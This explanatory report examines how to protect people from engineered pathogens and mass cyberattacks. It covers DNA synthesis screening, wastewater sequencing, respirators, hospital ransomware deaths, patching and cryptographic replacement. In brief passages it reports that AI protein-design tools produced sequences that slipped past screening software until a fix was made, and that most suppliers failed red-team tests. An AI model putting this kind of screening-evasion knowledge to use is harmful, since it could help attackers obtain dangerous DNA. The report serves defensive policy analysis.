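Some measures work only if millions of people cooperate. Bollyky and colleagues found that countries where people trusted the government, and especially one another, had fewer infections. Among middle-income and high-income countries, those with more trust also had higher vaccination rates. If the link is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 13 per cent, and doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by about 40 per cent.

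These are associations, and trusting societies differ from others in many ways that the researchers may not have accounted for. Similar results within one country make the link a little more credible. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* used surveys from 2002 to 2018 and found lower COVID-19 mortality where people had trusted one another more before the pandemic. Governments have no quick way to raise trust between neighbours, but they can more easily avoid losing the public's trust in government, for instance by explaining the reasons for a policy, which the smallpox campaign failed to do.

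### Panic and neglect

Public health experts often describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily after a frightening event and then let the systems they funded decay as other priorities take over. The American mask reserve followed this pattern after 2009, and there are signs that it is repeating after COVID-19.

Governments have amended the International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to report dangerous outbreaks, and in May 2025 they adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement. But countries can't sign the agreement until they finish an annex on sharing samples of new pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Negotiators now hope to do so by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

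Money and political support have been harder to keep. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, and that August its health department cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type of vaccine that had reached people fastest in 2020. In August 2026 the German government planned to cut global health funding and crisis preparedness while increasing defence spending (Sassmannshausen, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*, 2026). The United Nations' draft declaration for world leaders, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), describes the world as "still insufficiently prepared".

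At the World Health Summit in October 2026, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to break the cycle by treating preparedness as "biodefence", a part of national security rather than an optional health expense, according to Sassmannshausen's *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*. Defence budgets are rising, so this could bring steadier funding, though the companies would also profit from it. But steady funding can still be spent badly. The managers of the American stockpile had a security budget every year, and they spent much of it on a vaccine for one feared weapon while the masks ran out.

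## What would protect people from an engineered pathogen?

In the first months of an engineered outbreak, people would depend mostly on respirators and clean indoor air, because these work even against a pathogen nobody has studied. Screening DNA orders can make an attack harder to prepare, and sequencing can reveal an outbreak sooner. A vaccine could end the outbreak, but even the most ambitious plans allow about three months to develop one.

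### How a designed pathogen differs from a natural one

A natural outbreak usually starts in one place, but an attacker could release a pathogen in several cities at once. If cases double every three days, an outbreak that begins with 100 infections is about 20 days ahead of one that begins with a single infection. Contact tracers would have many chains of infection to follow from the start, and closing borders would achieve little.

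An engineered pathogen might resist existing drugs or escape existing vaccines, in which case a stockpile built for known diseases would not help much. Routine laboratory tests detect known genetic sequences, so they could miss it. Doctors would have to learn from their first patients how long people are infectious, who is most at risk and which treatments help. This was partly true of COVID-19, but scientists could draw on years of research into related viruses, and a designed pathogen may not behave like its relatives.

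Attackers can't test a new pathogen on a population, so it may spread badly or not at all. The trials with novices found only a modest effect from the AI models of 2025, though Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. An airborne pathogen also has to travel in droplets or particles, and a good filter catches those regardless of the pathogen's genes.

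### Denial: screening DNA orders

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers, and some print it themselves on benchtop machines. To screen an order, a supplier compares it with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. Biosecurity specialists favour screening at synthesis because that is when a design on a computer becomes physical material (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Large suppliers began screening voluntarily in the late 2000s, but smaller ones were still screening inconsistently in 2024.

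On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, those suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through software verified by NIST, the federal standards agency. They must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for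 Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and the policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The largest gap in the policy is buyers who take no federal money. They carry out an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that serves only such buyers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in the journal *Science*, quotes scientists with other concerns. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

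A law could apply to private buyers, and NTI wants Congress to merge House and Senate bills into one that covers every supplier. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The DNA companies have a commercial reason to support it, since firms that screen now compete with others that skip the expense.

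Few other countries have binding rules. Britain's guidance is voluntary. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would make suppliers check each customer's identity and legitimate need, refuse suspicious orders and report them, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Ministers first debated the regulation in June 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reported, and Mehta and Hopkins expect its adoption in 2027. China has no national rule, though some of its largest suppliers belong to an industry group that screens. An American law could still affect suppliers abroad, because the United States buys 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep those customers. Mehta and Hopkins therefore think it could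 reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

AI tools for designing proteins can produce altered versions of a dangerous sequence that screening software may not recognise. Microsoft researchers found this weakness and worked quietly with the people responsible for the software to fix it, according to the company's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that the software flagged 97 per cent of the altered sequences after the fix. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* later tested four updated programs on short pieces of such sequences. Two detected them reliably, and the other two improved after a further upgrade.

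These are good results, but they come from altered versions of known threats. A design that resembles nothing on record would be harder to catch. Suppliers also have to use the software properly. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* reports that 36 of 38 suppliers failed a red-team test, in which testers play the attacker. False alarms may be part of the problem, because staff have to look into each one. In another test, an average of 34 per cent of the results from a standard search tool wrongly pointed to a dangerous sequence.

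Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the industry only just met the first target, nearly a fifth of suppliers would still not screen fully, and an attacker needs only one of them. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep outsiders from knowing which suppliers might let an order through. Screening on this scale would probably stop careless attackers and expose some careful ones. Gronvall calls screening one tool among many and also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

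### Detection: how many people are infected before anyone notices?

Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have the same severe, unexplained illness. If people spread it for weeks before they become seriously ill, doctors may discover it very late. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a virus that nobody was looking for. BioWatch cannot do this because it tests only for a short list of agents. Wastewater is a convenient sample because a whole town contributes to it without anyone visiting a doctor.

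The largest American effort, a network called CASPER, collected 1,206 wastewater samples from 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. The sites serve 13 million people, about 4 per cent of the population. Justen, Rushford and colleagues (2026), in *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*, report that the results followed the rise and fall of COVID-19, influenza and another common respiratory virus in patients. This confirms that the method picks up real infections, though recognising a new virus is harder than tracking a known one.

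The signal in wastewater is extremely faint, and its strength varies. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, compared studies of wastewater from different places. If 1 per cent of people in an area caught COVID-19 in a week, the virus would account for between 0.4 and 240 of every billion fragments read, depending on the study. A CASPER sample contains about a billion pairs of fragments, so the same outbreak could leave hundreds of traces in a sample or none. Grimm and colleagues suspect that sewers and laboratory methods explain much of the difference, so better methods might make detection much cheaper.

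Researchers who built software to look for signs of genetic engineering in wastewater estimate that a laboratory could run one of the largest sequencing machines weekly for about $1.5 million a year. For a virus that shows up in sewage as readily as the COVID-19 virus, this system would typically raise an alert once 0.2 per cent of people in the monitored areas had caught it, or 26,000 people in a population of 13 million. Ten times as much sequencing would bring the share down to about 0.02 per cent, or 2,600 people. In a trial on 35 billion pairs of genetic fragments, the software raised 14 alerts. Staff could quickly dismiss 13 of them, and the other was a real engineered sequence, though a harmless one that laboratories use as a tool.

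Doctors in Wuhan identified the COVID-19 virus when probably less than 0.1 per cent of the city had caught it, so a wastewater sequencing system of this size would not have detected it sooner. Sequencing is more valuable against a disease that causes mild or no symptoms for a long time. An outbreak that starts outside the monitored towns will be larger by the time it reaches them.

Laboratories can detect viruses at much lower cost by using a panel that concentrates chosen viruses before sequencing. Grimm and colleagues found that this cut the yearly cost by a factor of 24 to 29 when the goal was to detect a COVID-like virus before 0.01 per cent of people had been infected. But a panel works for the viruses on its list, and it may make the laboratory less likely to notice an unexpected one. An engineered pathogen may not be on the list, so some untargeted sequencing is worth its higher price.

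Hospitals could also sequence samples from patients with unexplained illness, who are far more likely than the average resident to carry a new pathogen. Between 2014 and 2019, Canadian researchers paid 124 to 519 Canadian dollars in sequencing materials for each stool sample, according to *Clinical Metagenomics Is Increasingly Accurate and Affordable to Detect Enteric Bacterial Pathogens*. With preparation included, the lowest cost was 145 dollars, compared with 25 dollars for an ordinary test for four common bacteria. At 145 dollars each, 100 samples a week would cost about 750,000 dollars a year. If 1 per cent of those patients had the new disease, a week's samples would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one case. Prices for blood or throat samples may differ.

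### What is a month's warning worth?

If infections double every three days, they double ten times in 30 days, which multiplies them by about 1,000. A government that detects the outbreak 30 days earlier therefore starts its response with, for example, 1,000 infections instead of a million.

This assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that people don't change their behaviour before the alert, and that officials take as long to act on an early alert as on a late one. If infections double every six days, they grow 32-fold in the same month. If the response slows the growth but doesn't stop it, the country gains time but may eventually have nearly as many infections as with a late alert.

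By the same arithmetic, ten times as much sequencing would lower the share infected at detection from 0.2 to 0.02 per cent and gain about ten days. A laboratory takes roughly five days to get from a sample to a result, long enough for infections to triple. Halving that delay would gain two and a half days at much less expense.

### Barriers: respirators, filters and far-ultraviolet light

A disposable N95 respirator costs about a dollar, and a reusable one, with a rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters, typically costs $20 to $40. American workplace regulators assume that either kind, fitted properly, cuts what the wearer breathes in by at least 90 per cent. Field results are much less impressive. In a large randomised trial among American clinic staff, 8.2 per cent of those given N95s caught influenza in a season, compared with 7.2 per cent of those given surgical masks, a difference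 that could easily be chance. But staff wore them only near patients and could catch influenza at home or on the bus. The trial is good evidence that respirators do little when people wear them for part of the day, but much weaker evidence about the effect of wearing them wherever the disease spreads.

To estimate the effect of widespread respirator use, suppose that a share *c* of people wear respirators, and that each respirator blocks a share *e* of the pathogen both going out and coming in. The average infected person then gives off 1 − *ce* times as much pathogen as before, and the average healthy person breathes in 1 − *ce* of what reaches them. Transmission depends on both, so the reproduction number falls to (1 − *ce*)² times its original value.

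If 60 per cent of people wear respirators that block 70 per cent of the pathogen, the reproduction number is multiplied by (1 − 0.6 × 0.7)², or 0.34. A reproduction number of 3 falls to 1.01, and the outbreak barely grows.

The formula assumes that people mix at random, that the risk of infection is proportional to the dose, and that respirator wearers have as many contacts as everyone else and wear their respirators everywhere they might catch the disease. The table shows results with some of these assumptions changed.

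| Who wears a respirator that blocks 70% | Reproduction number (3 without respirators) |
|---|---|
| 60% of people, everywhere | 1.01 |
| 90% of people, everywhere | 0.41 |
| 42% of people, everywhere | 1.50 |
| 60% of people, but the respirators filter only the air breathed in | 1.74 |
| 60% of people, but not at home, where a third of infections happen | 1.67 |
| The same, with cleaner air halving the remaining infections outside the home | 1.34 |

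In the Bangladeshi villages with a free-mask programme, 42 per cent of people wore masks. If a well-run campaign could not get half of people to wear a mask, 60 per cent in respirators looks optimistic. The usual reply is that people cooperate more when they are frightened, as postal workers did after the anthrax deaths. A disease more deadly than COVID-19 would probably raise use in the same way, though nobody has measured this for respirators, which are less comfortable than cloth masks. Even 42 per cent respirator use halves the reproduction number compared with none, which gives hospitals and vaccine makers much more time.

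Two of the other problems have practical solutions. Many reusable respirators have a valve that releases the wearer's breath unfiltered, so governments that want to slow an outbreak should buy models without one. In the last two rows, infections at home alone account for a reproduction number of 1, so the outbreak will keep growing unless infected people can isolate from their families, perhaps in hotels.

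Air filters protect people in a room without their having to do anything. How much they help depends on how often they clean the room's air. In a classroom of 240 cubic metres where ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, two portable cleaners that each filter 480 cubic metres an hour add the equivalent of four more air changes. Going from two air changes an hour to six cuts the steady level of floating particles to a third. At about $200 per cleaner, this costs $16 for each of 25 pupils, plus electricity and new filters. Filtering reduces infection across the room much more than infection between two children whispering to each other.

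The best-known evidence that cleaner indoor air reduces infections comes from primary schools in the US state of Georgia in late 2020. Schools that combined better ventilation with filtration had 48 per cent fewer COVID-19 cases than schools that did neither. The schools chose their own measures, and those that bought filters may have been more careful in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller.

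Far-ultraviolet lamps kill or disable microbes in the air while people are in the room. Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet light can burn skin and eyes, but far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength, and the outermost layer of skin and the film of tears absorb most of it. In a room-sized test chamber in England, lamps reduced airborne bacteria by about 98 per cent while researchers kept releasing more, a reduction that no filter that fits in an ordinary room could match.

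Nobody has shown that the lamps prevent a comparable share of infections in real buildings, where people also infect one another at close range or in rooms without lamps. The lamps produce some ozone, which can irritate the lungs in a badly ventilated room, and long-term safety data are limited. They cost from several hundred to a few thousand dollars each. Supporters answer that the physics is sound and that people should learn how to install the lamps before a severe pandemic begins. That argument justifies trials now in care homes, barracks and hospital waiting rooms, and perhaps some manufacturing capacity. It is a weak case for putting lamps in every building, particularly while filters are cheaper and better understood.

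### Vaccines and drugs: the 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have safe and effective vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat being recognised. The first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

Doing much of the vaccine work before an outbreak can save time. About 25 families of viruses are known to infect people. Scientists can develop and test a vaccine against one member of each family, then change the vaccine's target when a new relative appears. This would help against an engineered virus that was still recognisably part of a known family, but less so if it differed in the parts the vaccine targets.

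AI may speed up parts of developing tests and treatments. Designed proteins can capture a pathogen so that a test can detect it, or bind to a virus's surface as a possible treatment. Researchers have already made some that bind to influenza and COVID-19 viruses (*Protein design, generative AI and biological security*). Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that such uses deserve at least as much attention as the threats. But after a protein binds to a virus in the laboratory, developers still have to show that it is safe and works in patients, then manufacture it, and AI shortens those steps much less.

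The mission's annual progress reports have repeatedly found that treatments lag behind vaccines. This is a serious weakness against a designed pathogen, because treatments are the only medical help for people who are already ill.

In May 2025 the US health department cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna for mRNA vaccines against pandemic influenza. Three months later it ended 22 other mRNA projects. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, offered up to $54 million, less than a tenth of the cancelled sum, which allows a late-stage trial of one of Moderna's influenza vaccines to go ahead.

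Even if a vaccine is developed in 100 days, other measures have to slow the outbreak until people receive it. Suppose 1,000 people are infected on the first day and each round of infection takes five days, so that 100 days is 20 rounds. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the twentieth round would have about 3.3 million new infections. At 1.1 it would have about 6,700, and at 1.01, the result of the respirator example, about 1,200. Making and delivering the vaccine after day 100 would add more rounds. Spending on respirators therefore makes the vaccine programme more valuable, because more people are still uninfected when the doses arrive.

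### Keeping essential workers protected and at work

Most people can reduce their contacts for a while if others keep food, water, power and hospitals going. The workers who do this can't stay at home, and a small rise in their absence rate can leave services short of staff much more often. Suppose a control room has eight people on a shift and needs at least six. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being absent, it falls short on about one shift in 26. At 20 per cent, it falls short on about one in five. This assumes that workers fall ill independently, but they share a room and may infect one another, so the real risk is higher.

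In spring 2020, New York's electricity grid operator had 37 staff live at its control centres for weeks to keep them from catching COVID-19. Living on site works for a few dozen specialists but not for bus drivers or nurses. Larger groups can work in fixed teams that never meet, so that one infection takes only one team off work. These workers also need tests, priority for vaccines and somewhere to stay if a relative is ill. Some will stay at home out of fear unless employers can protect their families too.

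Reusable respirators are probably the cheapest way to protect all essential workers. A hypothetical country of 50 million people might have 6 million of them. Giving each worker a $30 facepiece and four pairs of filters at $10 a pair would cost $420 million, and the filters would last 24 weeks if each pair lasted six. If facepieces keep for ten years and filters for five, replacing them would cost $66 million a year, or about $1.30 per resident. Giving each worker a new $1 disposable respirator for each of the 120 shifts in those 24 weeks would cost $720 million, and replacing that stock every five years would cost an average of $144 million a year.

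Limited shelf life is a real drawback of any stockpile, and Canada had to throw out two million expired respirators. Reusable respirators reduce this waste because the facepiece outlasts the filters. Employers could also issue them in advance, so that workers with the right size at home and some practice wearing it could use it on the day of an alert.

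## What would protect people from a mass cyberattack?

A mass cyberattack would do least harm in a country where attackers have few ways in, a break-in at one organisation does not spread to others, staff can run essential services by hand, and engineers can restore the systems quickly. The cyberattacks and outages of the past decade killed far fewer people than wars or pandemics. But most hit a few organisations at a time or lasted only hours, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if hundreds of hospitals lost their computers for weeks.

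### How a failed system harms people

| Service | How its loss harms people | A real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Doctors can't see test results, scans or allergies | Ireland, 2021: the health service shut down its computers nationwide |
| Electricity | Home ventilators, lifts and traffic lights stop | Ukraine, 2015: about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
| Water | Taps run dry, and dialysis clinics can't treat patients | Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, 2023: staff ran a pumping station by hand and the water kept flowing |
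| Fuel | Ambulances and generators run out | United States, 2021: a pipeline that carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel closed for five days |
| Payments | People can't buy food or medicine | United States, 2024: many pharmacies couldn't process insurance claims |
| Food | Shops can't sell or reorder stock | Sweden, 2021: the supermarket chain Coop closed most of its roughly 800 shops when the tills failed |

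The reaction to an attack can add to the disruption. The American pipeline's owner shut it down as a precaution, and panic buying then emptied thousands of petrol stations. Failures also spread from one service to another. Without electricity, card terminals and petrol pumps stop at once, and phone masts stop when their batteries run down.

### Deaths in attacked hospitals

On 12 May 2017 WannaCry, software that locked computers and demanded money, spread around the world. It infected 34 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS) and disrupted another 46. A researcher found a way to stop it that evening. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared hospital records for the following week with the rest of that spring. The infected trusts had about 6 per cent fewer admissions and cancelled about 13,500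 outpatient appointments. Other hospitals took the displaced patients, so national totals barely changed.

Ghafur and colleagues found no rise in deaths in emergency departments. This is only weak evidence that nobody died because of WannaCry, since it leaves out people who died on a ward or whose cancer doctors found late. However, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reports that trusts affected by WannaCry scored about 7 points higher in 2017 on a mortality index, where the average is normally 100. But for a one-week attack to raise a whole year's deaths by 7 per cent, that week's deaths would have had to be almost five times the usual number, and somebody would have noticed. Hospitals with neglected computers probably had other problems too, which could explain the higher score.

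The evidence is stronger for attacks that lasted longer. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) examines 74 attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 that used ransomware, software that locks an organisation's systems until it pays. It uses records from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, to compare each attacked hospital with others in the same state but outside its local area. Patient numbers fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths rose by 34 to 38 per cent. An earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found that nothing about a hospital consistently predicted when it would be attacked, so the attack is the most likely cause of the extra deaths.

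The increase amounts to 69 to 76 deaths in six years, according to *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies. That is about one death per attack, counting only Medicare patients. At the same rate per hospital, an attack on 1,000 hospitals would kill about 450 Medicare patients.

The real toll of such an attack would probably be much higher, because patients in the attacks so far could go to other hospitals. The draft found that neighbouring hospitals absorbed most of the displaced patients without a rise in deaths. *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware* reports that in California, emergency visits at attacked hospitals were down 16 per cent in the second week, and visits to nearby hospitals were up 7 per cent in the third.

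Even this much crowding may have been dangerous. Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals next to one under attack, in which the share of people who survived with good brain function after their hearts stopped outside hospital fell from 40 to 4.5 per cent. The numbers were probably small, since 4.5 per cent could be one patient in 22, and chance may explain some of the fall. In a mass attack, the neighbouring hospitals might have no working systems either. Rural patients are already close to being without a working hospital nearby, since their nearest unattacked hospital was four to seven times as far away as it was for city patients.

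The review finds particular risk for people who need treatment within minutes or hours, such as stroke patients, and for people who depend on digital systems and can decline quickly, such as diabetics with electronic glucose sensors. It also reports that when staff had to work without computers, some clinicians reconstructed chemotherapy doses from memory, and if staff missed an allergy at admission, nobody was likely to catch it later on the ward. More than half of the 316 harms on the review's list come from Reddit posts, so the list is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

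### Keeping one break-in from becoming thousands

The NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017 was designed to destroy data. It started in Ukraine and spread within hours to companies around the world, and the White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, which took ten days. Its engineers needed a copy of the directory that controls who can log in, and the only one they found was in Ghana, on a server that a power cut had happened to disconnect. The drug company Merck lost so much production that it borrowed doses of its vaccine against human papillomavirus from an American government stockpile.

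Maersk got its offline copy by luck, but any organisation can make one deliberately and practise restoring from it. Dividing a network into sections also helps, because an infected office computer then can't reach the machines that control a pump or a scanner.

### Two accidents that cut off services

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. According to the American Hospital Association (2024), some American hospitals noticed little, while others delayed, diverted or cancelled procedures, and some emergency call centres went down. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often couldn't receive the correction. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, and it took about ten days to get 99 per cent of the affected computers working. This was a mild case,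 because CrowdStrike knew the cause and wanted to help, and no data was destroyed.

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours. Investigators found a technical cause and no cyberattack, but people would have been without power just the same if hackers had caused it. The official count was eight deaths, seven of them in Spain. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared the deaths recorded each day with the number expected from earlier years, the season and the temperature. It found 167 more deaths than expected in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the increase.

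The official count therefore probably missed most of the deaths, though the size of the toll is uncertain. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) had earlier estimated 147 deaths in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, with a range that included zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate fell to 72 over the full week, and its range also included zero. Some of those who died may have been frail enough to have died within days anyway. The researchers found no clear increase in deaths in Portugal and could only suggest reasons, such as better backup power in care homes.

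Four of the eight officially recorded deaths in the blackout were caused by carbon monoxide or fire from what people used in place of mains power. At least one other person died when a home ventilator failed. *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) found that no Spanish ambulance service had a plan for a power cut. In some areas, calls to 112, the emergency number, did not connect. Some services had older radios that didn't rely on the phone network, but many staff did not know how to use them. Most petrol stations couldn't pump fuel. Managers suspended non-urgent ambulance journeys to cope with the surge in demand.

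### Why Ukraine's defence held

Ukraine had years of practice in dealing with cyberattacks on its power grid. In December 2015 attackers switched off substations belonging to three electricity companies. Crews drove out and closed the switches by hand, and power returned within six hours, although the companies worked without some of their normal controls for months. A second attack a year later cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. In April 2022 Ukrainian specialists, working with Microsoft and the security company ESET, stopped an attack on another power company before it caused a blackout.

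When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its cyberattacks disabled thousands of satellite modems in the first hours and destroyed data at government agencies, but the Ukrainian state, banks and railways kept working. Many experts had expected the invasion to begin with a crippling cyberattack.

One reason was outside help. An American military team had spent the previous weeks looking for intruders in Ukrainian networks. Hours before the invasion, Microsoft detected new data-destroying software and updated its antivirus program within three hours to recognise it. Starlink satellite terminals arrived within days and replaced some of the lost connections.

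Ukraine also moved government data out of the country. Its law had required much of this data to stay in Ukraine, but parliament changed the rule a week before the invasion. Within ten weeks officials had transferred many of the government's most important systems to data centres abroad. This protected them from missiles as well as hackers, and a Russian missile hit a government data centre early in the war. Estonia had taken the same precaution in peacetime, agreeing in 2017 to keep copies of essential state records in Luxembourg.

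It's hard to say how much credit the defence deserves. Russia may have expected to capture the country within days and wanted its networks intact, and missiles were a surer way to destroy a power station. Some later attacks also did serious damage. In December 2023 attackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest phone company, and cut off about 24 million mobile customers. Air-raid sirens failed in some towns, and Kyivstar needed about a week to restore all its services. In December 2024 an attack took state registers of property, births and marriages offline for weeks.

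The railways coped better. When an attack stopped online ticket sales in March 2025, passengers queued at stations for paper tickets and the trains ran on time. The company had kept its train operating systems separate from its ticketing systems, and still had staff who could sell tickets by hand.

### AI on the defender's side

Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting access to their strongest cyber models, as Anthropic does by offering Mythos only to approved organisations. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories of an open letter called this period the "defenders' window" and predicted more numerous and complicated attacks in the following months (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). The window lasts only until open-weight models catch up, which takes about six to seven months at the recent pace.

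The head start helps large companies with security teams most. A rural waterworks may have no one who could use such a model or even apply for access. It benefits mainly if the makers of its software use AI to find and fix flaws before selling or updating the product.

A more ambitious use of AI is to prove that software lacks certain flaws. Ordinary testing runs a program on many inputs and looks for crashes, but it can't rule out a crash on an input that nobody tried. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input of a given kind. It used to be too slow for most software. Proving one small operating-system kernel, seL4, correct took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote for 123 widely used open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. In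 the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The no-crash guarantees cover only inputs under 64 megabytes, at 239 points where testing software feeds data into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They also apply only to a mathematical model of a type of processor that few office computers use. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, and an intruder with a stolen password doesn't need a bug. Still, memory errors in shared libraries are among the most dangerous flaws, because one mistake can expose thousands of products. Removing them from the libraries would help the waterworks even if its staff didn't know about the change.

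### Finding a flaw is faster than fixing it everywhere

Software fixes protect people only once they are installed. About two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw that the attack exploited. Ghafur and colleagues cite a finding by Britain's National Audit Office that none of the affected NHS organisations had followed advice to install it.

Hospitals and water plants have reasons to be slow to install software fixes. Their staff must first find every device that contains the faulty software, and many sites have no complete list of their devices. A scanner's manufacturer may have to approve any change, because an untested update could make the scanner give a wrong reading. Installing the fix usually means switching the device off, and a treatment plant can stop its pumps only at certain times. Some equipment is 20 years old, and its maker no longer issues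 fixes.

The table shows the share of systems still vulnerable when attackers are ready to use the flaw, assuming that the number of vulnerable systems halves every set number of days as organisations install the fix.

| Time to fix half of the remaining systems | Attackers ready after 60 days | After 20 days | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% | 63% | 89% |
| 10 days | 2% | 25% | 71% |
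| 2.5 days | Almost none | 0.4% | 25% |

If AI cuts the time attackers need to prepare from 60 days to 5, organisations have to install fixes 12 times as fast just to hold the vulnerable share of their systems at a quarter. AI can also find bugs faster than organisations can install the fixes. A hospital whose technicians can safely install 20 fixes a month will fall further behind each month if better bug-finding produces 100 a month.

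AI can speed up some of the work of updating devices, such as testing whether a fix breaks anything or listing which devices need it. But it can't shut down a pump for an update or give a hospital a spare scanner to use in the meantime. Installing every update automatically and everywhere at once is also risky, as the CrowdStrike update showed. Sending each update to a small share of computers first would catch most such faults and delay the full rollout by only a few hours. Where a device can't be updated, the best protection is usually to disconnect it from the internet and restrict which other machines can reach it.

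### Replacing the cryptography

An even larger repair job began on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages private and lets a computer check that a message or software update comes from the right sender. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the affected methods rather than just correct a mistake in the code.

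The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. This secrecy slows attackers, but it also leaves hospitals unable to tell which devices to replace first.

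The work has advanced quickly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on a proposed signature method and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. These attacks did not affect systems in use. By December the companies were reporting weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. A water company will probably take longer, because some of its controllers have the old methods built in and may need replacing. It can start with engineers' remote connections to the plant and the checks on software updates. Older devices can stay in service for a while behind a newer machine that encrypts their traffic. The new standards will not protect encrypted records that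 someone has already copied, such as patients' files.

### Working by hand

Fixes will arrive late in some places, so services also need a way to run without their computers. The Government Office of Estonia's *Cyber threats* rates a successful attack that significantly affects vital services or national security as "likely" within two years. Estonia's cyber doctrine begins with the instruction "Choose what must not fail" (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, *National cyber resilience in the age of AI*, 2026).

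At a hypothetical water company, two people in a control room can run 30 pumping stations. If the controls fail, each station may need someone there day and night. Each post takes about five employees to fill, so running all 30 stations by hand would take 150 people. The company therefore has to choose which stations to keep running. If six can supply the hospitals and enough drinking water for everyone else, it needs only 30 trained people. It can find them among its maintenance crews and recent retirees, but it has to train them beforehand on the valves at those stations.

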